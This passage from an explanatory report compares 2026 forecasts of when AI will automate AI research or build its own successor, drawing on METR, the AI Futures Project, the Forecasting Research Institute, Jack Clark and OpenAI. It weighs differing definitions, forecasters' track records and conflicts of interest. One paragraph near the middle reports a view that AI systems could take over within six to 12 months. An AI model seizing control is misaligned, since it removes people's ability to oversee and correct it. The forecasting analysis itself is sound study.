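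Another version of the question supposed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The question is useful because it separates whether full recursive self-improvement arrives from how fast it proceeds, and the answers show that informed people don't take the speed for granted.

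METR calls the pilot's results only suggestive, since the groups were tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The results are also hard to check against METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic, because the pilot's baseline was 2018 to 2024, while the doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, when the industry had already sped up.

### Forecasts made in 2026

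In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, a forecast that best fits full recursive self-improvement. He imagines telling a system, "Make a better version of yourself", and having it do the whole job autonomously. The Hindustan Times describes the event as an AI system being *capable* of this, so the forecast could come true at a company that kept all its researchers. The new version might also be only slightly better, so the forecast could come true without AI development speeding up.

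OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is not an estimate of how likely OpenAI is to succeed, and it doesn't clearly fit any one of the three scenarios. If people still set the research priorities, as they do for the company's automated "intern", the result would be compounding gains.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time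 horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. An automated coder would fit the compounding-gains scenario, since people could still choose what to research.

The group's dates moved only slightly in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

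The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research decades before it met that standard in law or teaching, so the panel's dates can't be matched to any of the three scenarios.

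### Revisions after METR's assessment

Five days after METR's November report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. Lifland says his median had been around 2030, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

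A company has such a system when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The company might still do better with both, so full recursive self-improvement would be possible at that point but not certain. The group also estimates a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group calculates from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given under 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

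| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

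The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so a date in 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having begun, but more on how much research taste AI already has. In the median run of the full model, AI matched a typical researcher's taste by September 2026. That fits the *TasteVal* results better than it fits the rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

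The dates also depend on METR's central estimate, although METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that increase too, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7, and the group's August forecasts would look much less wrong. An observation that seemed to have less than a 4 per cent chance may be due to a faulty model or a faulty measurement.

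Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most extreme short-term fears as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such dangers are more likely a few years away.

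Other evidence from November supports later dates. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Naam calculates that AI completes 80 per cent of real tasks inside the companies only when the tasks would take a human no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The AI Futures Project's forecast relies heavily on the one company whose figures show a doubling.

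### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in what people were forecasting:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Closest scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark, in Axios | AI builds a better version of itself without human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Full recursive self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Depends on who sets the direction |
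| Kokotajlo, in April | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median of mid-2028 | Compounding gains |
| Lifland and colleagues, in November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Close to full recursive self-improvement |
| METR's pilot, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | Compounding gains or full recursive self-improvement |
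| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | None |

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast date by decades. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

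The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and there are then even odds of arrival by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. The panel's unconditional median would therefore be later. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown; one would delay them.

The remaining differences are about research taste, compute and the returns to research. Someone who thinks AI already has a typical researcher's taste will expect full automation soon, while someone who thinks taste needs a new paradigm could reasonably expect it decades later. Views on compute can also split one person's forecast between early and late dates. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI laboratories thought general AI would arrive either during the rapid build-up of chips, which can't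 last much beyond 2030, or long afterwards. If a forecaster gives 45 per cent to the years before 2030, 10 per cent to the 2030s and 45 per cent to later, the median is around 2035, in the decade the forecaster considers least likely.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, says recent benchmark results suggest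 that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research also look too low so far. *METR Time Horizons* suggested early in 2026 that models might speed up research inside AI companies about twofold by early 2028, if time horizons kept growing at their current rate. METR found a similar speed-up more than a year ahead of that date. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected progress to speed up only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His forecast would still be right if the actual speed-up were at the bottom of METR's range.

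In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. Eleven months later, an unexpectedly large speed-up led them to bring their forecast forward. They calculate that AI's effect on the pace of research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By Naam's estimate, however, the scenario's prediction for the length of real tasks that AI can do was more than a hundred times too high.

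This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that benchmark progress is about to slow. It is a weaker guide to when AI will build its own successor, because forecasts of that can't yet be checked. Forecasters who were too cautious about AI's progress on well-specified tasks could still be too optimistic about its research taste.

### Whose opinions these are

None of these groups is a representative sample of AI researchers. Only 14 per cent of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 10 per cent. It recruited people who had published at leading academic venues, and probably reached too few researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less there. It also collected answers in December 2024, before Claude Code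 existed, so its forecast of 2042 was 21 months old when the survey appeared in September 2026. The 2016 survey's forecast was 2061, and a new survey might well give a date earlier than 2042.

Company researchers can see unreleased models, but they also have a reason to impress investors. Axios calls the Anthropic announcement that accompanied Clark's forecast partly "a positioning play". Academics face the opposite pressure. One told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion with their peers risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff said they had seen one objection after another fail as models improved. This experience is relevant, but the interviewees also pointed out that firm believers are the most likely to leave academia for these companies.

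Independent forecasters have fewer financial reasons to exaggerate, but many of them know one another. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has also warned of superintelligence within a year. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since tightened its conflict-of-interest rules.

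A bigger problem is that the November revisions aren't independent of one another. Lifland and his colleagues say METR's report influenced their revision more than anything else did, and Christiano's predictions also followed it. Their agreement should therefore count for little more than the report itself, and outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence.
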